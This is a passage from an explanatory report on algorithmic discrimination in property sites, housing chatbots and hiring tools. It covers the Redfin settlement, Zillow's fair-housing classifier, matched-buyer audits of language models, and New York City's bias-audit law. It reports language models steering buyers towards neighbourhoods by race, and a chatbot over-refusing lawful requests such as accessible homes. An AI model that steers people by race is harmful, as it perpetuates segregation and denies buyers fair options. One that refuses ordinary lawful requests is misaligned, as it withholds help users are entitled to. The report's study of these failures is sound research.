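Redfin paid $4 million without admitting a violation. The money was for the groups' legal and investigation costs and for programmes to monitor compliance and expand home ownership, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2022). Redfin also agreed to advertise to non-white customers, recruit a more diverse workforce and appoint a fair housing compliance officer.

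Under the main change, Redfin may not use a minimum home price for five years to leave customers with neither a Redfin agent nor a partner agent, an outside broker who pays Redfin a referral fee. It may still use price to decide which of the two a customer gets. RESPA News also quoted a requirement for a monitoring system to detect price thresholds that are higher in mostly non-white regions than in mostly white ones.

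Referring buyers to partner agents is a plausible less discriminatory alternative. On a $150,000 home, the broker in the example would earn $2,250 but, after paying its own agent, lose $2,250 on the sale. If it referred the buyer to a partner who earned $3,750 and passed on 30%, it would receive $1,125 for very little work. The buyer would get an agent, and the broker would make money on a customer it used to turn away.

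The monitoring system has a narrower effect. It can detect a case like Detroit's, but a uniform $300,000 threshold would satisfy it and still give Redfin's own agents 80% of homes in one district and 30% in the other. Redfin said in its defence that, at equal prices, its employees were more likely to serve non-white neighbourhoods than very white ones. That is relevant to a claim of disparate treatment but does not rebut the disparate impact claim, which arises because prices differ between neighbourhoods.

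Other brokers also prefer expensive homes. HousingWire suggested that Redfin was unusually exposed because it employs its agents, so a manager's price rule is company policy. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Diane Houk, emphasized the website more, which automatically told buyers across a metropolitan area that they would get no service. Redfin's software applied its preference consistently, which made the preference easy to challenge. A thousand independent agents who each avoid cheap homes may do as much harm, but a claimant would struggle to identify a common practice, a difficulty the women who sued Wal-Mart also faced.

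### Steering without knowing anyone's race

A price rule is at least visible. Property sites also rank homes by signals that can follow racial lines without anyone intending it.

One signal is the behaviour of similar buyers. Suppose Eastfield and Westfield have homes of the same size and price, but most people who have saved homes in Eastfield are black and most who have saved homes in Westfield are white. When a new user saves an Eastfield home, the site looks at past users who saved the same one. Of the other homes they saved, 60% were in Eastfield and 10% in Westfield, so the site shows Eastfield homes first. The user may have been equally willing to live in Westfield, but now has to scroll to find homes there. Without any data on the user's race, the site has passed on the pattern of earlier choices, some of which were influenced by human steering.

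Listing descriptions can have the same effect. *Using AI to Understand the Complexities and Pitfalls of Real Estate Data*, by engineers at Zillow, the largest American property site, explains how software turns a description into a numerical representation that can be used to find similar homes. If agents describe homes in black and white areas differently, the software can treat two homes as similar because of the words agents use about their neighbourhoods. Zillow's engineers themselves acknowledge the risk of bias linked to protected characteristics.

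School and crime data are a harder problem because many buyers want them. School ratings tend to rise with parents' income, and crime figures depend partly on where the police patrol, so both can correlate with race. A site that puts highly rated school districts first for everyone moves demand away from many black and Hispanic areas, including demand from buyers who have no children.

Removing school data would make searching much slower for some users. Suppose 100 homes are within a family's budget, and 15 of them are near a school that suits their child. Without a school filter, the family has to check all 100 to find those 15, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each. Families with time or a well-informed agent will manage, but others may give up. A site can avoid most of this extra work by keeping the filter for people who choose it, while no longer using school ratings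 in the default ranking. It can also replace the single score with specific facts, such as class sizes or support for disabled pupils.

Weakening the similar-buyer signal may also reduce clicks only slightly. Suppose the user has a 3% chance of clicking on each of the top ten homes. The site could reserve two of the ten places for affordable homes in districts the user has not looked at, where the chance is 2%. Expected clicks per page would fall from 0.30 to 0.28, or about 7%. The site would reserve two places for every user, so it would not need to know or estimate anyone's race, whereas LinkedIn had to know or estimate gender for its re-ranker.

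### Chatbots and Zillow's classifier

Property sites began offering conversational search in 2023 through plug-ins for OpenAI's ChatGPT. That June, for *Will chatbots make housing discrimination worse* (2023), Inman asked ChatGPT which parts of Los Angeles were mostly Latino or mostly black, and it readily named areas such as Boyle Heights and Leimert Park. Zillow and other large American sites withdrew their plug-ins the same month over fears of breaking fair housing law, according to Online Marketplaces' *New Open Source Zillow Tool Identifies Potentially Discriminatory AI* (2024). For Zillow, part of the value of compliance was therefore being able to offer the product at all. Its listings have since returned to ChatGPT through an app.

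Zillow's *Navigating Fair Housing Guardrails in LLMs* (2024) describes three ways to keep a chatbot within the law. Engineers first instructed the language model to refuse requests that mentioned protected groups, but it refused too much, including a request for a home with accessible features. Another method, a list of forbidden words, was more predictable but could not take context into account. If the list included "Indian", for example, it would block searches for Indian Wells, a city in California.

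The third method was a classifier, a smaller model that labels text as compliant or not. Zillow uses it to check the user's message before it reaches the chatbot and the chatbot's answer before the user sees it. In *Breaking new ground in generative AI*, Zillow lets whoever builds the chatbot decide what to do with flagged text. Its own design replaces that text with a standard message. Zillow released the classifier as open-source software in May 2024.

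*FairHome* (Bagalkotkar, Karmakar and colleagues, 2024) explains how Zillow built the training data. The team started with property searches and questions customers had asked the ChatGPT plug-in. Few of these broke the rules, so legal experts wrote unlawful examples, and a language model inserted discriminatory phrases into ordinary queries. Annotators labelled answers sentence by sentence, because a long answer might contain only one unlawful sentence. Paraphrases and other automatic variations brought the total to about 75,000 examples.

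They then compared the classifier with other methods on 100 queries, using two measures:

Precision = violations correctly flagged ÷ everything flagged

Recall = violations correctly flagged ÷ all violations

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden phrases | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, without examples | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Large, with examples | 0.91 | 0.78 |
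| Zillow's classifier | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The classifier missed about one violation in six and raised no false alarms. But a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of lawful messages would still have about a 60% chance of raising none in a test of 50 lawful queries. Because violations are rare in real use, even that error rate could make most refusals mistakes. If a chatbot received a million messages and 1% were violations, the classifier would catch 8,400 violations, miss 1,600 and block 9,900 lawful messages, so more than half of its refusals would be wrong.

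Some unwanted refusals would remain even if the classifier reproduced its labels perfectly. The annotators' rules allow a wheelchair user to ask for ground-floor bedrooms but treat a list of cheap rentals for a single mother as a violation. The restriction is intended to keep family and marital status out of housing decisions, but here it would deny help to a person the law is meant to protect.

The classifier also evaluates each text separately, so it cannot detect whether a chatbot treats users differently. If a chatbot sends black families to one set of suburbs and white families to another, and praises the parks in both, every sentence may be compliant. Detecting this requires the same test that investigators use on human agents, in which two people who differ only in a protected characteristic make the same request.

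### Testing models with matched buyers

Liu, So and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this kind in *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 168,000 prompts about renting or buying in the ten largest American cities where minorities together form a majority, and varied the home seeker's race, sex, sexuality, family status and source of income. GPT-4 steered people by race and sent minority home seekers to areas with fewer opportunities. Its suggestions for people of unspecified race resembled those for white people, a pattern the researchers call default whiteness.

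Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, extended the test from GPT-4, now several generations old, to seven later models in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. They work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, which had sued Redfin. They prompted each model to act as a local estate agent recommending zip codes to a black, Hispanic or white buyer, or to a buyer of unspecified race. Some prompts added one of four sets of preferences, and others added both the preferences and an instruction to infer the buyer's priorities. Repeating every combination 20 times gave 2,880 answers per model, each with five zip codes.

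Their measure was Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. For black buyers, one ranking ordered zip codes by their share of black residents and the other by how often the model recommended them. The formula, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of zip codes and d is the difference between a zip code's two ranks. Suppose there are five:

| Black residents | Share of recommendations | Two ranks | d² |
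|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 35% | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 20% | 3 and 3 | 0 |
| 20% | 5% | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 and 4 | 1 |

The d² column adds up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. A value of 1 would mean the model recommended places in exact order of their share of black residents, and 0 would mean no relationship.

These were the statistically significant results for black buyers:

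| City | Race only | With preferences | With inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Grok 0.52 | Claude 0.55, GPT-4o 0.46 | Gemini 0.47, Claude 0.45 |
| Los Angeles | Mistral 0.90, GPT-4o 0.60, Claude 0.57 | Gemini 0.58, Claude 0.42 | Gemini 0.59, Claude 0.36 |
| New York | Llama 0.37 | Mistral 0.39, Claude 0.38 | Claude 0.45 |
| Houston | Claude 0.55 | Llama −0.24, Grok −0.41 | None |

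In any given cell, most models showed no significant effect. Across all three racial groups, there were 63 significant results out of at most 252, and 50 of them pointed towards areas where the buyer's own group was more numerous. Chance alone would produce about 13, split between the two directions. So the general pattern is real, though some individual results may be due to chance. Mistral's 0.90 looks like the strongest result, but its reported p-value of 0.002 implies a sample of only about eight zip codes.

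In the most telling example, from Chicago, the buyers were families with two small children who wanted a quiet area, good schools, parks, safety and community. GPT-4o and Claude directed black families mainly to mostly black zip codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on an index of opportunity, and everyone else mainly to the North Side. By contrast, requests for a single-storey house within budget and within 30 minutes of downtown generally produced no steering outside Houston. Vague requests seem to leave the models more room to infer a buyer's preferences from race.

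The opportunity index needs careful interpretation because it counts high rents as an advantage, along with high incomes and low poverty, and a buyer with little money might consider high rents a disadvantage. Test results in one city also may not predict results in another. In Houston, models steered Hispanic buyers away from Hispanic areas, and adding preferences reversed the effect for black buyers. Telling the model to infer priorities weakened steering in some cases and strengthened it in others, so it is not a reliable remedy.

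Samad and colleagues explicitly stated each buyer's race. Real clients seldom do this, and a model may have treated the mention as a sign that race mattered to the buyer. The researchers also switched off web access, and the models they tested have since been replaced.

### A test with a fixed list of flats

In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (September 2026), Lo tested newer models and found almost no difference by identity. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Lo wrote 150 requests from imaginary renters in New York. With each request, the model received 120 real listings, 40 of which met the renter's requirements, and had to choose five. The request included either no name, a name that Americans associate with white people, a name they associate with black people, or a statement that the renter had a housing voucher.

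Of 48 comparisons of rent, commute and other outcomes, 47 showed no significant effect of identity after correction for the number of tests. In the exception, Claude recommended slightly cheaper flats to voucher holders. Another 105 comparisons, of the recommended flats' neighbourhoods, showed no significant effects. GPT-5.6 Luna's typical recommendation was in an area where 4.7% of residents were black, whether the renter's name suggested a black or a white person.

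Lo's test does not show that newer models have stopped steering, because it also differed from the earlier test in using weaker signals of race and a list of flats that the researcher had already chosen. Reordering a list does not involve choosing which districts to search, which is where Samad and colleagues found steering. The flats were also expensive, in areas with a median household income of around $158,000, so the list included few poor neighbourhoods to steer anyone towards. Lo acknowledges these limits and estimates that the main test could have missed an effect of $50 a month on rent.

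The models performed much worse at finding good flats. In 39% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna recommended a flat when the list contained another that was at least as good on rent, commute and bedrooms, and better on at least one. Typically, the better flat was $900 a month cheaper and 3.5 minutes closer to work. The 39% figure depends heavily on how many suitable flats the list contains. A more stable result is that when renters said rent mattered most, the recommended flats still cost about $606 a month more than the five cheapest suitable ones, or over $7,000 a year.

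This loss fell on everyone about equally, so it is not discrimination, but it affects the choice of design. Lo recommends using ordinary code to filter the listings and sort them by any explicit rule, and using the language model to understand requests and explain results. Code finds the cheapest flat every time, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna included it in only 54% of answers when there were 80 suitable flats. This design would also give the model fewer chances to guess where a person belongs. Nobody has yet tested directly whether it reduces steering, but if it does, a platform could improve both relevance and fairness with one change.

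### When the user asks for an area by its residents

The home seekers in the audits had not asked for neighbours of a particular race, but some people do. A recent immigrant may want neighbours who speak the same language, and a black family may not want to be the only black family on the street. Whether a chatbot that answers such requests is steering depends partly on what one thinks the law protects.

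One argument for answering is that the Fair Housing Act restricts people who sell, let, finance or advertise homes, and does not stop buyers from choosing a home for any reason. Anyone can look up a district's racial make-up in the census. An assistant that provides it does not hide the rest of the city, and the user can still ask for other areas. Refusals also fall mainly on people who mention a protected characteristic. Zillow's engineers worried that an overcautious chatbot would alienate users who already face barriers.

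The case for refusing starts with the agent's conduct. Zillow's engineers describe steering as relying on the protected characteristics of either the client or the neighbourhood, and say it perpetuates segregation as well as harming the client. On this view, the client's consent is not enough, because other people are affected. If white buyers ask for white areas and an assistant always complies, black areas lose potential buyers and homes there lose value. An assistant also could not easily help the black family but refuse a white family's mirror-image request without treating users differently by race.

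A platform can often meet a request without ranking areas by race. Bagalkotkar and colleagues' rules generally allow searches for homes near a place of worship but forbid searches for a Christian neighbourhood. A Muslim family can therefore ask for flats within walking distance of a mosque, and an immigrant can ask for a school that teaches in Spanish. This works when the user wants a service or a building, but it does little for the black family, who are worried about how the neighbours will treat them.

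Proxies such as "safe" or "good schools" call for a different approach, because a housing assistant that refused them would be nearly useless. The strongest objection to the models' behavior in Chicago is that they interpreted the same words differently depending on the buyer's race. No user had asked for that, so the buyer's freedom to choose cannot justify it. An assistant could ask what the user means by a good school, then apply the answer the same way for everyone. That is safer than guessing, since instructing the models to infer priorities worked unevenly.

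Current assistants follow different policies. Zillow's engineers want a chatbot to decline to answer and leave clients free to do their own research, as they expect a licensed agent to do. General-purpose chatbots have been more willing to answer, as Inman found in 2023, and the newer models Lo tested refused none of the requests that included a name or mentioned a voucher. Neither Lo nor Samad and colleagues asked for an area based on who lives there, so their studies don't show how newer models would respond to that request.

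Zillow's engineers think such a question may be lawful in ordinary conversation but falls under fair housing law once it is part of a property transaction. That line is hard to draw now that Zillow's listings are available inside ChatGPT. A user could ask ChatGPT which districts are mostly white, then ask the Zillow app for homes in those districts. If the app received only the district names, Zillow's classifier would have nothing to flag.

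## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

Researchers tested housing chatbots on their own initiative, and no law required the companies to publish tests of their own. New York City does require bias audits for some hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to use certain automated tools to screen people for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

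The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing that figure, and need not change or stop using the tool. But other discrimination laws still apply, and a claimant can use the published figure as evidence.

### Which tools count

The law covers a tool that meets three conditions. The tool must produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. It must use machine learning or a similar technique, in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. The employer must also use the output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement when screening people.

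The city's final rule, adopted in 2023, narrowed the third condition. An output now meets that condition only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool. The first weights the score at 40% and experience and education at 30% each, so the law covers its use of the tool. The second weights the score at 33%, experience at 34% and education at 33%, so the law does not apply, although the score affects the result almost as much. Someone outside the companies who sees only the job posting cannot tell the two employers apart.

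The law covers only people who have applied for a specific position and employees being considered for promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer needs no audit to scan a bank of CVs, contact potential candidates or invite applications. LinkedIn's recruiter search and Facebook's job advertisements are therefore outside the law. Workday's grades can be inside it, but the employer, not Workday, must ensure that an audit takes place. The job must also be based at least part of the time at an office in the city, or be a remote job attached to one.

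### From audit to notice

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The audit must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two, but it need not cover age or disability. The required audit would have missed the alleged age cut-offs at iTutorGroup and would not test the age claim against Workday.

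The employer must post the results on the employment section of its website, with the number of applicants and the rate and ratio for each group. It must also state the source of the data, how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown, and when it began using the tool. This summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The rule does not require the employer to offer another process.

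A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day of use without a valid audit and each failure to give notice count as separate violations.

### Ratios for selections and for scores

If a tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratio from each group's selection rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score of all applicants and then calculates

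Scoring rate = members of the group who score above the median ÷ all members of the group

Impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the highest scoring rate of any group

Suppose a tool scores 400 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 100 | 58 | 58% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 56 | 56% | 0.97 |
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.86 |
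| Black women | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.62 |

By sex alone, 53% of men and 47% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.89. By race alone, the rates are 54% for white applicants and 46% for black applicants, a ratio of 0.85. Both comparisons pass the four-fifths test, and the low rate for black women appears only in the table that combines sex and race.

The median is a poor substitute for the cutoff an employer uses. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But an employer with 100 applicants of each sex might interview only the top 20. If 16 of those are men and 4 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

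Combined groups also produce low ratios by chance. The rule uses seven racial categories and two sexes, which makes 14 combinations. If each contained 100 people and the tool were neutral, the lowest rate would typically be about 41% and the highest about 59%, a ratio of roughly 0.7. The groups can be much smaller. One of the city's examples gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33 based on 12 people.

Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they report its size and rate. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but Wright and colleagues found that these exclusions removed 20% of the ratios in the audits they collected, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

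### How pooled data can hide a disparity

Several employers may share one audit of the same tool, even if they are not hiring for similar jobs. An employer can rely on that audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Nine other employers | 1,800 of 4,500 (40%) | 1,800 of 4,500 (40%) | 1.00 |
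| Pooled audit | 2,000 of 5,000 (40%) | 1,900 of 5,000 (38%) | 0.95 |

All ten employers can publish the ratio of 0.95, so a woman who looks up employer A won't learn that its own ratio is 0.50. In the pymetrics data, the overall ratio was also acceptable despite disparities in some positions. Pooling gives small employers enough data for a meaningful test and lets them share the cost. The rule could keep these benefits and also require each large employer to publish its own figures.

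Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include results from the same analyses.

Missing data caused more uncertainty. Auditors may not estimate an applicant's race or sex, as Meta does with surnames and postcodes, and many applicants decline to state them. In the sample, 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the gaps could change each result. If a tool selected s of a group's n known members, and x applicants are of unknown group, the true selection rate lies between

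s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, for a reported ratio of 0.90, and the sex of 20 other applicants is unknown. If all 20 are women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate is 37.5% and the ratio is 0.75. If all 20 are women whom it selected, the ratio is 1.08. Under an extreme assumption like the first, 70% of the ratios in the sample could have been below 0.8. That share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants were distributed across groups in the same proportions as the others.

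An employer with too little real data may use test data instead, and the city sets no standard for test data. At least one audit used scores from a random-number generator, which are the same on average for every group regardless of how the real tool scores them.

### How many employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

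The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, or may have decided that theirs was out of scope. Others may not have known about the law, or may still have been looking for an auditor. An employer could also have emailed its notices, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs, or posted its audit where they failed to find it. Or it could have had an audit done and withheld the results, which would be a breach if the law covered its tool. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for situations where outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

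The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law can change an employer's conduct without producing an audit. The employers that replied may not be typical, and the sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates.

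Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, would fail that test. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. This suggests that employers with bad results are not publishing them, but the auditors' impressions are not enough to establish how many.

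Gerchick and colleagues later found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is closer to the earlier result than it seems, because a full audit contains up to 23 ratios. If each had the earlier sample's 2.3% chance of being low, about 41% of audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios involved race or groups combining race and sex, where small numbers make chance results more likely, and none came from comparing men with women overall. Employers are therefore willing to publish some low ratios, but perhaps mainly those they can attribute to small samples.

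Some employers stopped publishing audit reports. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Other employers replaced the old report with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, concluded that the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was ineffective. The auditors interviewed officials, examined procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline and rechecked the department's work.

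The department relied mainly on complaints from the public but received very few, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The test calls showed one reason, as 75% of them never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post for a consultancy that sells bias audits.

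The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The department had seldom consulted the city's technology office, although it had arranged to get technical help there.

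The department had taken those 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, so its review could detect flawed audits but not employers that had published none.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of tools where needed. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. The first two refusals undermine its claim about non-compliance, because the department has no good way to find violations that nobody reports.

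WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement under Sam Levine, who became the department's commissioner in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and has made algorithmic decisions one of the department's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that his strategy emphasised existing laws. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how these tools affect employees. It is too early to tell how much of this effort will go into bias audits.

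### Publish, leave the scope or stay silent

An employer with a covered tool can publish an audit, change its process so that the law no longer applies, or do nothing. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for doing nothing at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Separate penalties for missing notices could raise the total.

To illustrate the incentives with invented figures, suppose an audit costs $20,000 a year. If the ratio is good, publishing it adds no further cost. Publishing a bad one might raise the yearly chance of a $5 million discrimination suit by two percentage points, which adds an expected $100,000 a year.

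| | Employer with a good ratio | Employer with a bad ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Stay silent, 2.5% chance of detection | $13,700 | $13,700 |
| Stay silent, 10% chance of detection | $54,750 | $54,750 |
| Stay silent, 25% chance of detection | $136,900 | $136,900 |

If one in ten employers that published no audit drew a complaint each year, and only a quarter of complaints reached the department, the chance of detection would be 2.5%, and both employers would save money by not publishing. At 10%, the employer with the good ratio publishes and the other does not. Moderate enforcement can therefore produce many reassuring audits while those of the worst tools go unpublished. The employer with the bad ratio saves money by publishing only if the chance of detection is above about 22%.

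These sums assume the maximum penalty for a whole year. If the department penalised only 30 days of use, the total would be at most $44,000. The employer with the bad ratio would then save money by staying silent even if it was certain to be caught, so more inspectors alone would not change its decision.

An employer may not know its impact ratio before it pays for an audit. The audit could create evidence against the employer, which gives it another reason to do nothing, although the expected saving from fixing a disparity early could easily exceed $20,000.

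Leaving the scope of Local Law 144 is often the cheapest option. The employer in the earlier example needs only to cut the score's weight from 40% to 33%. If the change is genuine, the employer owes no penalty under the law, whatever the chance of detection. Some employers misjudge the boundary, though. Wright and colleagues found statements that a company did not rely solely on automated tools, but the law still applies if the score counts for more than any other factor. An employer outside the law's scope can also still face a claim under Title VII, which can apply to a hiring practice however little weight the employer gives it.

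A vendor has no duty under the law, but its customers need audits, and a good result helps it sell the tool. In a preliminary search soon after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues found five audit reports posted by vendors and 14 by employers. A vendor can also spread the cost of one pooled audit over many customers, which makes publishing cheaper for each customer, but applicants learn less about any one employer.

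Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit their audits to a public register and keep old versions available. A register would make it easy to see which employers had stopped publishing, but it would not reveal those that had never published unless employers also had to declare which tools they use and why they consider those tools outside the law's scope.

Lawmakers could also bar claimants from using a published audit as evidence. In the example, that would cut the cost of publishing a bad ratio from $120,000 to $20,000, the same as for a good one. But it would deny rejected applicants some of the best evidence they could get, and since the law has no pass mark, a lawsuit may be the only way to force an employer to fix the tool.

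## Federal withdrawal and new state laws in the United States

New York City kept its audit law but barely enforced it. The federal government has gone further since April 2025 by telling its agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact law wherever they can, though Congress has not changed the statutes. Platforms that complied mainly because they feared a federal agency now have less reason to spend money on compliance, unless private plaintiffs and states take the agency's place.

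### What the agencies have withdrawn

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). It made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed every agency to give such enforcement low priority. Agencies had 45 days to review pending cases and 90 days to review existing court settlements. These are the main steps around the order that affect jobs and housing:

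| Date | Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | EEOC takes down its guidance on AI in hiring | Still withdrawn |
| September 2025 | Housing department puts intentional discrimination first and revokes guidance | In effect |
| 30 September 2025 | EEOC stops investigating charges based only on disparate impact | In effect |
| December 2025 | Justice Department removes disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money | Final |
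| January 2026 | Housing department proposes to delete its disparate impact rule | Apparently still a proposal |
| June 2026 | Justice Department tells the EEOC that its guidelines are unconstitutional | Binds the EEOC, not the courts |
| July 2026 | EEOC proposes to end workforce demographic reports | Apparently still a proposal |
| October 2026 | EEOC votes to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records | Approved by the commission |
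| November 2026 (planned) | EEOC rescinds the Uniform Guidelines | Apparently not yet final |

The EEOC's May 2023 AI guidance explained how to apply the four-fifths rule to hiring software and warned employers that they could be liable for a vendor's tool. The National Law Review found that only a landing page with broken links and a video remained in its place. Sources disagree about when the agency gave up disparate impact cases. *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, from the consultancy DCI Consulting, says investigations ended in September. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that the EEOC dropped its pending cases about a month after the order. In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its Obama-era guidance on conviction and arrest records (Colvin, 2026).

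The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave platforms the most detailed federal advice on ad delivery in its *Guidance on Application of the Fair Housing Act* (2024). The guidance described a mortgage lender that asks to advertise across a whole metropolitan area, but the platform predicts who will respond and shows the ad only in wealthier, whiter neighbourhoods. HUD advised platforms to audit delivery and to test new targeting categories for proxies. Seventeen months later, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, HUD gave priority to intentional discrimination and revoked guidance that it considered inconsistent with the Act's text. Meta's housing settlement, the strongest federal check on ad delivery, was also due to expire in June 2026.

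Other departments have made similar changes, with less effect on platforms. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) covers schools, and NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* covers the government's own hiring.

Complaint figures are a poor measure of how discrimination has changed since then. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), private fair housing groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 housing complaints in 2025, down 13% from 24,001 in 2024. Over the same period, attempts to cut federal funding forced some of the groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services, so they could take fewer complaints. HUD refused to share its figures for the first time since the Alliance began these reports in 1996. Littler found that the EEOC filed about as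 many employment lawsuits in fiscal 2026 as in fiscal 2025. That total does not show which kinds of discrimination the agency has stopped pursuing.

### What an agency cannot withdraw

How much liability an agency can end depends on where that liability comes from. The Justice Department's December 2025 rule concerned Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Title VI's ban on disparate impact existed only in regulations, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private people cannot sue under them. Once the department deleted its regulations, nobody could enforce the ban against the organisations it funds.

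Title VII is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. Only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* points out. If the Uniform Guidelines were rescinded, employers would lose the usual framework for checking their own practices but could still face disparate-impact claims, according to Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*.

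The Fair Housing Act falls between the two. Its text does not mention disparate impact, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. HUD (2026) proposes to delete the regulation that sets out how to prove such a claim. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), whose title is premature because HUD has only proposed the change, notes that courts would still have to allow these claims. But the Court could reverse its own reading of the Act more easily than it could strike down the disparate-impact provision in Title VII.

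Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue under both statutes. A home seeker can go straight to court within two years. A job applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, even if the agency will not investigate it, and can sue after receiving a notice from the agency.

The federal withdrawal still makes applicants' cases harder. The EEOC can demand a company's records before any lawsuit, while an applicant must first sue and survive a motion to dismiss. Title VII also allows emotional distress and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. An applicant who wins on disparate impact can recover back pay, legal fees and a court order, which may not be enough to interest a lawyer unless thousands of people sue together. The EEOC supported Derek Mobley against Workday in 2024, but it may side with the defendant when the next plaintiff brings a similar claim.

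Plaintiffs may also lose some data. Larger employers have reported the race and sex of their workforce each year since 1966, and the EEOC has used the reports to choose and inform investigations. EEOC (2026) proposes to abolish them. Olson and Savage reported that the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Former Democratic commissioners replied that the agency will miss patterns of discrimination without the reports. The reports are of limited use against a recommender because they do not record who saw a vacancy or how software ranked applicants.

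### Does disparate impact push companies towards quotas?

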